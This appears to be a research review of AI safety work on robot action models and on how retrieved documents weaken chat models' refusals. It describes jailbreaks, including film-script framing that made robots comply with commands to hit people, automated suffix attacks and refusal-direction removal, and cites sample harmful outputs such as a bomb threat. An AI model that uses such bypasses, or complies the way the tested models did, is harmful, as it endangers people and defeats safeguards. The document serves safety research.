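ShieldVLA learns an estimate of this value. Training rewards only progress on the task when the estimate is clearly positive, and only a return to safety otherwise. The margins come from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which rates camera frames on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The robot doesn't need this model after training.

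In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's cost was 21 to 74% lower than SafeVLA's. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction of 57%, although the five reductions average about 47%.

They also measured SafeVLA again, counting a run as successful only if it had no violations. SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of search runs and 34% of fetch runs, well below the 86.5% and 63.7% that Zhang and colleagues reported for completing the tasks with or without violations. Its average safety costs were similar in both papers, so the stricter definition probably explains most of the gap. If so, SafeVLA completed the task but committed a violation in more than a quarter of runs. ShieldVLA raised the success rates to 68% and 49%, but about half of its fetch runs were still unfinished or unsafe.

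*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the limit on cost but adds a video model that predicts the future violations a movement would lead to.

### Stopping partway through a task

A chat model that normally refuses may continue a harmful answer if someone supplies its opening words. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, from November 2026, tested OpenVLA-OFT for a similar weakness. In simulation, the original policy began a task, and a version trained to suppress that task then took over. The takeover came either ten control steps after the gripper started to close or halfway between that point and the task's completion.

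One version had learned to return to its resting position, much like the policies trained on HazardArena's refusal demonstrations. When it controlled the robot from the start, it never turned on the forbidden stove. It turned the stove on in 97.5% of runs when it took over early in the task, and in every run when it took over later. Its training examples for the stove had all ended before the robot made contact, which probably explains why it didn't stop after that point. In another task, it took over while the robot was carrying a bottle. It never finished placing the bottle, but in 65% of runs it caused an accident, such as dropping the bottle.

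The paper's own method is called State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI). It takes demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaces the arm movement at every moment with a command to stay still, while the gripper keeps its current command. A robot that is holding a bottle therefore learns to go on holding it. The policy trains on these examples and on ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks, with equal weight:

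loss = error on holding still + error on permitted tasks

The table gives averages over three sets of tasks. The first two columns cover runs after a takeover, and the last covers other tasks from their normal starting positions.

| Policy | Forbidden task completed | Physical accidents | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Trained to do the forbidden task wrongly | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
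| Trained to return to rest | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

A further comparison shows that training has to cover states in the middle of a task. When the holding examples came only from before the gripper closed, the policy still avoided the forbidden tasks from the start but completed 99 to 100% of them after a takeover. Spreading the same number of examples over whole demonstrations lowered the completion rate after a takeover to 0.6%.

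SAFI doesn't teach a robot to recognize danger in general, so someone has to choose each forbidden task, supply demonstrations of it and train a new version of the policy. The tests also included only tasks where holding still is a suitable response. A robot with an unstable load might need to put it down, and one pressing against a person should back away.

Holding can also fail over time. In one task, the gripper was still touching the bowl in 72.5% of runs after 220 control steps, but in 32.5% after 440. Staying still can be harmful too, and Li and colleagues list attacks that freeze a robot among the threats to vision-language-action models (VLAs).

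### Unlearning a behaviour

Unlearning is meant to remove something a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get the unwanted examples wrong. In the stopping tests, this destroyed the permitted skills too, and the arm's commands kept reaching their limits.

Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, argue that an unwanted behaviour in a VLA can have several sources. An edit to the visual encoder may remove the trigger but leave the habit of making a certain movement, while an edit to the language backbone may leave a misleading visual shortcut. Their method therefore changes the visual encoder first, then the projector that connects it to the backbone, and finally some of the backbone's upper layers. It chooses these layers by comparing two gradients:

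significance = size of forget gradient / size of retain gradient

A layer with a gradient of 6 on the examples to forget and 2 on the others scores 3, so a small change there should affect the unwanted behaviour more than other behaviour. Training then increases the error on the examples to forget and pushes the model's outputs away from its original responses, while keeping the error low on everything else.

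On real-robot recordings with the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, VLA-Forget and gradient ascent both scored 93 for forgetting, but task success was 78% with VLA-Forget and 40% with gradient ascent. VLA-Forget had a much smaller advantage over negative preference optimization, a stronger existing method. It did 3 points better on forgetting, 4 on task success and 3 on safety violations, while results typically varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs.

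Ranjan and Polyzou describe the removal as approximate. The stopping study adapted VLA-Forget to OpenVLA-OFT and found that the resulting policy almost never completed a forbidden task from the start, but completed one in 31% of runs after a takeover and caused accidents in 20%. This was a reconstruction on a different model, so it doesn't directly test the original method. But it illustrates a general problem with unlearning for robots. Training a policy not to place a bottle doesn't determine what it will do with a bottle already in its gripper.

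### Knowing when not to reword an instruction

Some robotics papers use "refusal" for something other than declining a harmful task. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) leave the robot policy π0.5 unchanged and train a separate 4-billion-parameter model to reword its instructions during the task. They call this language steering, although it doesn't change the policy's activations. Rewording can help when a robot fails at "put the bowls away" but would succeed with a different phrasing.

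Rewording can also make the robot perform worse, especially in unfamiliar scenes. A second component therefore predicts how much rewording will improve the success rate, and the system "refuses" to reword unless the prediction exceeds a threshold. Jeong and colleagues choose this threshold with conformal prediction, a method for controlling how often a system makes a particular error. They collect cases in which rewording made performance worse and set the threshold so that only a share α of the predictions for those cases exceed it. With α = 0.1, that would be about ten out of 100 cases. If new situations resemble the collected cases, the system will reword in at most about 10% of the situations where rewording would make performance worse.

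In familiar environments, the method improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. But "harm" here means a lower success rate, and when the system declines to reword an instruction, the robot follows the original. The method could therefore make a robot better at a dangerous task. The same approach could calibrate actual refusals, but it would require a labelled set of dangerous and harmless tasks like those the robot will encounter.

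### Checking movements before the robot makes them

A runtime shield checks a robot's proposed movements and blocks unsafe ones. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which a vision-language-action model (VLA) and other planners propose 8 or 16 short movements at a time. A learned model predicts the outcome of each movement over the next two seconds, including the chance of a collision, and ranks the movements. Fixed rules based on the robot's shape, joint limits and braking distance then exclude any movement that breaks a limit. The learned model can't override these rules. If no movement remains, the robot works through a list of fallbacks: stop, back up to an earlier safe state, plan again, and ask a person to take over.

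In 600 simulated runs, the full system's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the rules alone. It was 3 points higher than that of the ranking alone, which could be due to chance. The share of collisions that the predictions missed fell from 21% to 14%. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a comparison "at matched recall", which is puzzling. Recall is the share of collisions that the predictions catch, so matching it should leave the share of misses unchanged.

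Other shields work with existing policies. *VLSA* (2025) adds explicit physical constraints while a VLA is running, without retraining it. It reports a 59.16% improvement in obstacle avoidance and a 17.25% increase in task success. A movement can be safe in itself but leave the robot with no good way to continue. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks candidate movements from SafeVLA's policies for predicted safety and for whether the robot can still complete the task.

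A shield that enforces fixed rules gives a stronger guarantee than training, but only for hazards the rules describe. Zhong and colleagues exclude sensor blind spots and unexpected loads from their guarantee. Rules about distances and joints also don't account for whether a liquid is hot.

Safety standards have a similar gap. ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, covers hazards of the machine, such as collisions, excessive speed or force, and failure to stop. Industrial standards assume a more predictable machine. Barez (2026) explains in *AI robots can go rogue* that they rely on engineers being able to map a robot arm's path and put a cage or laser tripwire around it. Engineers cannot map the path of a robot that plans its own actions in a kitchen. Such a robot could hand a knife to a toddler while staying within every limit on speed and force, because those limits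 do not restrict which actions the model chooses.

The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* argues that current work guards against a robot bumping into people, which it calls a solved problem, but leaves the model's decisions unguarded. The post is largely right that safeguards on physical limits don't cover the model's decisions. Calling collisions a solved problem is too optimistic for VLAs, given how many violations remained in the SafeVLA and ShieldVLA tests.

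### The case for context-aware safety

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in April, argues that the alignment of chat models is not enough for robots. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) explains the reasoning. Chat models can usually treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever asks. A robot also has to judge the situation, because the same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on what is in the room. For example, pouring hot water is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand.

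They also point out that the refusals robots inherit from chat models are easy to get around. Barez, a co-author, reports that the robots they tested rejected direct commands such as "hit that person" but complied when the request was framed as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places to put an explosive device.

These two arguments support different conclusions. The film-script attack shows that chat-model refusals are weak, which is also true in chat, and better refusal training might reduce the problem. A robot that refused every harmful instruction would still have the hot-water problem, because the instruction in that example is harmless. The contrast with chat is somewhat overstated, since chat models need context too, and OpenAI responded to that need by moving from judging requests to judging answers. Robots differ in that the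 relevant context can change after the task begins, for example when a child walks into the kitchen.

Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give the example of a hallway that a robot must navigate differently when it is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency. A fixed speed limit would be too loose for the crowded hallway or too strict for the empty one.

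Robey and colleagues recommend giving the model written rules, adding safety checks at several stages of the system, and training on data about when actions are safe. Barez puts more emphasis on protections that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Barez's protections could prevent a robot from striking someone, but they wouldn't stop it from leaving a power bank on a hot stove.

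### Written constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

The recommendation to give robots written rules comes directly from work on chat models, where a list of principles called a constitution guides the model's behaviour. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues adapted the idea to robots. They had AI models generate undesirable situations, write rules that would prevent them and summarise the rules into a constitution, rather than starting with abstract laws like Isaac Asimov's. An automatic process then amends the rules using difficult variations of the original situations, which tends to make the rules more general.

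To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark from real scenes and hospital injury reports. It contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The next version, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, tests common-sense physical knowledge, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether a robot should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. The right answers depend on the situation, so this version addresses part of what Robey and colleagues ask for. A constitution is therefore compatible with context-aware safety if the model can apply the rules to what the robot sees.

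Many robot policies can't follow instructions that tell them not to do something. Jang and colleagues' checkpoints all moved even when instructed not to, and π0.5 largely ignored the words "do not" in Grant and colleagues' tests. Adding a constitution to the instructions for such a policy would probably have little effect. The rules have to go to a language model that plans the robot's actions or supervises the policy.

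Even for those models, good answers on a benchmark don't guarantee safe behaviour. In Grover's trials, GPT-6 Astra attempted the same tasks that it recognised as dangerous when asked directly. The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing behaviour. Google released it with Gemini Robotics ER 2, its reasoning model for robots. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and reports when a task is impossible.

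Gemini Robotics ER 2 also handles a case where the surroundings change but the instruction doesn't. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats a model's judgment about what is appropriate as one of three layers, alongside physical and operational safeguards, and assumes that each layer has gaps.

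## How retrieved documents change refusal

The documents that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds to a prompt can make a language model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse. An and colleagues asked eleven chat models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs per question. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with the documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust model, rose from 0.3% to about 1%.

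The researchers kept the instructions as similar as possible. They told the model to use only its own knowledge when it had no documents, and only the documents when it had them. A third version allowed both sources and gave nearly the same results. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers and agreed with another automatic judge 85% of the time. Some of the rise in unsafe answers could therefore be judging error, since a long answer drawn from documents is easier to misjudge as unsafe than a short refusal.

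With retrieved documents, Llama-3-8B also gave unsafe answers in all 16 categories of harm, up from 7 without them. Its unsafe answers without documents most often involved legal advice, malware and financial advice. In some categories, what counts as unsafe depends on the setting. An and colleagues note that answering a legal question may be acceptable in a system built on a collection of statutes.

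### Unsafe answers from safe documents

The simplest explanation would be that the retriever found harmful text, but in Wikipedia it rarely did. An and colleagues counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if at least one of them contained a harmful answer to the question. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B answered unsafely after 7.9% of the safe sets and 31.5% of the unsafe ones, which gives the overall rate:

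0.947 · 7.9% + 0.053 · 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Sets containing only safe documents account for 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, or about 82% of the unsafe answers. A harmful document made an unsafe answer four times as likely, but such documents were too rare to explain most of the rise. The factor of four may also be too high, because most of the sets with a harmful document belonged to questions about malware, where Llama-3-8B was already weak without any documents.

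The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

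Zephyr had little safety training to lose. Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers mostly reflects a lack of skill, like MolmoAct2's low rate of harm in RoboHarm. When An and colleagues asked 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the paragraphs didn't contain the answer. Every other model answered at least 63% correctly and refused less than 5%.

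An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to escape a pursuit, and an article on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, although it had been told not to and would have withheld them in chat.

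To test how closely models keep to the documents, the researchers asked the harmless questions again with five random paragraphs. A model that used only these paragraphs would get nothing right. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly. Yet Llama-3-8B was among the models that drew on their own knowledge for harmful answers, so a model that keeps to the documents on harmless questions can still go beyond them on harmful ones.

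A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and unsafe answers became more common as the number of documents rose.

An and colleagues used two automated attacks that search for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful question. Most of the strings they found for Llama-3-8B without documents in the prompt failed once documents were added. Searching with documents in the prompt worked better, but adding the string to the question also changed which documents the retriever returned. A developer who tests only the chat version of a system can therefore miss weaknesses in the RAG version and find others that it doesn't have.

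### Agents that run their own searches

Many systems let the model decide whether to search and what to search for. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared plain chat models with agents that searched Wikipedia or the open web. They used four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they included versions of the open models altered with Arditi and colleagues' technique, which removes the refusal direction. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks involving misinformation, cybercrime and similar misuse. "Prompted" means that the agent also had safety instructions.

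| Model | Plain model | Refusal direction removed | Wikipedia agent | Wikipedia agent, prompted | Web agent | Web agent, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 10 | 62 | 68 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 58 | 65 | 75 | 62 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 24 | 63 | 79 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 46 | 57 | 70 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | – | 68 | 70 | 57 | 73 |

Every model refused less as an agent, by 7 to 29 percentage points. The margins of error were mostly between 6 and 12 points, so the smallest drops could be due to chance.

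Under the safety instructions, the agent had to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a search query and check its answer afterwards. The instructions raised refusal in eight of the ten comparisons, though never quite to the plain model's level. On another set of harmful prompts, the instructions lowered the refusal rate of GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent from 85% to 76%.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than models with their refusals removed. The SafeArena refusal rates don't show this, since every agent refused more often than the altered version of the same model. Questions about social bias support the conclusion better. On one set, Llama-3.2-3B refused 80% of the questions as a plain model, 74% without its refusal direction and 50% as a Wikipedia agent. But employment statistics can answer some of these questions,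 such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, so a drop in refusals there is weaker evidence of harm.

Their most disputed claim is that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". To test it, they built three Wikipedia agents on Llama-3.2-3B. The first made a single search and read one document, the second made four rounds of searches with ten documents each, and the third did the same as the second with better search queries. On a separate set of factual claims, the agents' top five results contained 27%, 17% and 50% of the relevant documents, respectively. Most of the fall in refusal came with the single document, and neither more documents nor better searches changed much.

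This supports the narrower claim that the number of documents and the accuracy of the search matter little. All three agents searched for text related to the request, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of unrelated text. Turning a chat model into an agent also changes its instructions, in addition to adding documents. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to summarising information, or that instructions to retrieve and answer may override safety instructions.

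Training a model to search makes the problem worse. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models they were built on, and up to three times as often after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Harmful answers were more common when the agent searched, especially when its queries were unsafe. This is a correlation, and a model already inclined to comply with a harmful request may also be more likely to search. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* reports that models can refuse a request and then issue harmful searches in the same response. It attributes the refusal to instruction tuning and the searches to search training.

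### Documents with and without the answer

If retrieval itself weakened refusal, it shouldn't matter what the documents contain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this by choosing the documents themselves instead of relying on a retriever. They used 346 harmful questions covering 20 kinds of harm, each with an answer or part of one in a Wikipedia article. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered every question in four conditions:

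- no documents;
- the article containing the answer;
- articles on the same topic that don't contain the answer;
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as birds or botanical gardens.

The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the specific harmful information requested.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
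| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

These figures measure accuracy, and an accurate response isn't always harmful. The researchers therefore also had three guard models judge the responses, and counted a response as harmful if at least two flagged it. In every model, harmful responses were most common when the documents contained the answer and least common when they were random articles. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the documents' content barely matters, because the model had the same instruction in both conditions.

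Retrieved articles on the same topic as the request had different effects across models. Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi gave slightly more, and Qwen gave many more. In one case, Qwen refused outright to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. With articles on the topic, its response noted that they didn't contain the information, then listed the steps. With random articles, its response contained only the note.

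The table shows little of this change in Qwen, presumably because the added harmful responses often contained information other than what was in the reference answer. The three guard models agreed only moderately with one another, although the overall trends were similar for each.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated refusals on safety grounds from those in which the model couldn't find the answer. The second kind became more common as the documents became less relevant, so the low rates with random articles are not evidence of better refusal. For example, when asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi without documents declined because the request was dangerous, but with random articles it replied that the documents were about gardening. Both responses are harmless, but only the first suggests that the model would still refuse if the documents contained the answer.

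The comparison has two other weaknesses. The models received one article when the answer was present but usually three in the other conditions with documents. The random articles could also be much shorter than those on the same topic. In the example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print, the three random articles total about 8,300 characters, compared with about 33,900 for the three on the same topic.

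An and colleagues had found that the safest models without documents tend to be the safest with them, but this held only partly here. Phi and Llama were the safest both with and without documents. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents, but the least safe when given either the answer or articles on the same topic.

### Pages that warn against the act

A document can discuss a harmful act in order to prevent it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested whether such documents protect a model. They collected 1,405 real web pages for 320 harmful requests and rated each page from 1 to 5 for stance, where 1 means that it opposes the act and 5 that it provides exactly what the request asks for. Their framework, AgentREVEAL, delivers the same page in different ways:

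- Control: the model receives only the request.
- Inline: the text of the page is already in the prompt.
- Agent: the model receives the request and a link together, fetches the page with a tool and answers.
- DEFER: the model fetches the page first, and the harmful request comes in the next message.

GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average scores across eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters were 1.80 for Control, 2.47 for Inline, 2.66 for Agent and 2.44 for DEFER. The share of responses scoring at least 3 rose from 28.7% under Control to 47.1% under Agent.

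Nawal and colleagues split the added harm into three parts:

added harm = α + β · B + γ · s

Here α is the effect of having a relevant page at all. β is the effect of the model fetching that page in response to the harmful request, with B equal to 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. γ is the effect of the page's stance s, which runs from 0 if the page opposes the act to 1 if it fully enables it.

The averages give β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22. Under Agent, harm was 2.25 with opposing pages and 2.91 with enabling ones, so γ = 0.66. An opposing page raised harm by 0.45 over Control, and subtracting β leaves about 0.23 for α. For an enabling page, the three parts add up to 1.11, the full rise from 1.80 under Control to 2.91. The equation summarises these averages but doesn't prove that the causes work independently.

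Surprisingly, the average score was higher with pages that oppose the act (2.25) than without any page (1.80). Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox and describe it as a 25% increase, although percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The average was higher in seven of the eight models, but the difference was statistically reliable in only five.

In one example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat in the bomber's voice when it had not retrieved a web page. After retrieving a fire-safety page on how to evacuate a building and record the details of a threat, it wrote the full threat and added a note that making such threats is illegal. In another example, Llama-3.1-8B retrieved an article debunking a piece of war propaganda, then rewrote an encyclopedia entry to support the propaganda, with citations that weren't in the article.

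Nawal and colleagues acknowledge a limit of the stance comparison. Opposing and enabling pages necessarily have different text, so they may differ in length, authority or vocabulary as well as stance.

### Evidence that the topic matters

Nawal and colleagues suspect that a page on the subject activates related knowledge in the model, whatever position the page takes. To test this, they kept the request and the instruction but substituted unrelated pages about malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux. Some of these pages gave instructions. Average harm under Agent fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below Control, so text about a different kind of wrongdoing didn't loosen the model's refusals in general.

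They also examined where the harmful details came from, using Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. When an opposing page increased harm, 88 to 90% of the three-word sequences in the response didn't appear on the page. In a smaller set of 25 cases, most responses shared more vocabulary with what the model wrote when its refusals were disabled than with the page.

A further test measured the probability that the model's response would begin with a typical refusal word:

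| Content supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Opposing page, harmful terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page | 77% | 79% |

Replacing the words about the harmful subject restored most of the refusal, even though the warnings and sentence structure stayed the same. This is good evidence that those words had weakened refusal. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers chose 50 requests per model for which the opposing page had already increased harm. The list of refusal words also includes "I" and "As", which can begin answers that aren't refusals.

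*RAG-Safety-Bench* found mixed results with same-topic documents, but its results agree quite well with those of AgentREVEAL when compared model by model. Both studies tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both, text on the topic clearly increased harm in Qwen and had no reliable effect in Gemma or Llama, if opposing pages are treated as the counterpart of articles without the answer. Half of the eight models in AgentREVEAL belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so its average probably overstates how common the effect is among chat models.

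The effect also depends on the kind of request. The questions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* ask for particular facts, so a model told to use only the documents can reply that the facts aren't there. That reply is harder to give when the request is for a threat or a misleading article, which the model can write from the topic alone. An and colleagues' questions included many requests of this kind, which may be why they found a clear rise in unsafe answers when models were given safe documents.

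### The small effect of fetching the page

Nawal and colleagues attribute the gap between Agent and DEFER to what they call commitment bias. They argue that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. The gap was positive in seven of the eight models but averaged 0.22 on the five-point scale, much less than the difference between related and unrelated pages. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it shrank from 0.41 at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion.

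DEFER also adds a message to the conversation, which could give the model another chance to refuse. The researchers checked this in six models by inserting a harmless greeting before the usual combined request. The greeting lowered harm by 0.10 on average, about a third of the 0.29 reduction from DEFER in the same test, so the order of events seems to have some effect beyond that of the extra message.

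DEFER uses the same tool as Agent, and its average of 2.44 is almost the same as the 2.47 for text in the prompt from the start, so using a tool is not harmful in itself. Most of the added harm was already present when the model only had a relevant page to read.

### Weighing the explanations

Access to the harmful information is the best-supported explanation. It produced by far the largest effect in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and harm in AgentREVEAL rose as pages came closer to providing what the request asked for. Part of the increase occurs because a model can't give a correct harmful answer it doesn't know, but models also refused less when the information was present. Access can't explain why warnings and harmless encyclopedia articles sometimes led to harmful answers. Their topic is the best explanation so far, at least in some model families.

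Much less evidence supports context length as an explanation at the scale of ordinary RAG. Random documents lengthened the prompt without increasing harm, although some of them were short. When Nawal and colleagues shortened the pages to 400-word summaries, the average increase over Control across six models fell from 0.92 to 0.58, so most of it remained. Selecting only the passages most relevant to the request left an increase of 0.88.

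Much longer prompts can raise or lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of padding, far more than a few retrieved paragraphs. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, though the results section reports a fall of half. Grok also stopped completing even harmless tasks at that length, so its lower refusal rate didn't mean it completed more harmful ones. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

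The form in which a model receives its context may also affect refusal. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested systems in which an encoder converts the context into a more compact representation. With compression, the models refused substantially fewer harmful prompts and still refused almost no safe ones.

The instruction to use the documents is the hardest explanation to test, because it usually comes with the documents. It can't be sufficient by itself, since the added harm disappeared when Nawal and colleagues kept the instruction but substituted unrelated pages. It may still be necessary. A model that has to answer from a source may treat a harmful request as a summarising task, but only when the source is relevant to the request. Results from Hadeliya and colleagues hint that the instruction is necessary. Some of their padding was Wikipedia articles related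 to the kind of harm, which the agent didn't need to use, and GPT-4.1-nano completed no more of the harmful tasks with these articles than with passages of fiction. A proper test would put the same relevant documents in the prompt with and without an instruction to use them.

### Larger and commercial models

Retrieval also reduces refusals in larger models, but by less. In the Gemma 3 family, Yu and colleagues found that searching Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate on SafeArena from 82% to 24% in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 91% to 70% in the 27-billion-parameter model. On simpler harmful prompts, the largest model's refusal rate fell only from 100% to 94%. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could browse and use other tools, refused 79% of those prompts, compared with 97% for a plain model.

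The Safe Source Paradox was much weaker in most of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested. An opposing page raised average harm by less than 0.1 in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3, by 0.39 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which four of the six models refused far more often when given an opposing page. Such requests made up a quarter of the full set, so including them would probably have made the average change negative for several models. Fetching the page also had inconsistent effects. Harm was 0.26 higher under Agent than under DEFER in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 0.37 lower in DeepSeek-V3.

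Some models avoid the problem by not searching. When Nawal and colleagues gave models a harmful request and an optional search tool, o4-mini used the tool for 1.4% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and Qwen2.5-3B for 85.1%. Not using the tool offers no protection in a system that retrieves documents before the model sees the request.

The newest commercial models in these experiments date from 2025, and GPT-5 appears only in the padding test. GPT-5's training could help with retrieved documents, since OpenAI's reward for safe completions penalises a harmful answer wherever the information comes from, but whether it does is an open question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because submitting the benchmark's questions would violate the providers' terms of service. They have asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

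## Reading and steering a model that uses retrieved text

A model that answers from retrieved documents can still draw on what it memorised in training. Researchers in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) have studied how models combine the two, mainly to catch unfaithful answers, which contradict the documents or add claims the documents don't support. This work also matters for safety because harmful details in an answer can come from either source.

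### Attention heads that copy from documents

Text in the prompt can affect the answer only through the model's attention heads, which each distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. Some heads, called retrieval heads, put most of their weight on the token that the model is about to copy. To find them, researchers hide a sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text and ask the model about it. A head gets credit for a generated token if its highest weight is on the same token in the needle. If it gets credit for seven tokens of a ten-token needle, its retrieval score is 0.7.

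*DySCO* (2026) reports that retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score used to identify these heads counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a document.

Researchers first treated retrieval heads as a fixed set for each model. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead identified them separately for each token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 did so at some point. Of the heads that copied at either of two consecutive steps, an average of 28% copied at both. Measured the same way, the overlap between the heads copying at a given step and the 20 that copied most often overall was 35%.

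To test whether these changing heads matter, the researchers ran each step twice, first to find the active heads and then with those heads switched off. This damaged the model's answers far more than switching off a similar number of heads from the fixed list or heads chosen at random. With 20 active heads switched off, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though several heads from the fixed list began copying in their place. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the procedure selects exactly the heads that have just attended to the right word. But it shows that a fixed list omits heads the model depends on, so a monitor that checks only such a list could miss much of the copying.

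Lin and colleagues also used the heads to choose which parts of a long prompt the model could use when answering questions. In four of five models, choosing heads anew at each step gave better results than using five fixed heads. Exact answers rose from 39.8% to 45.6% in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 42.8% to 38.4% in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

### Where memory competes with the documents

*Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) traces attention through the layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models and describes four overlapping stages. In the early layers, the words of a possible answer interact with the passage around them. Those words then become more strongly connected to the question, and after that to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. In the last layers, the answer from the documents competes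 with the memorised one.

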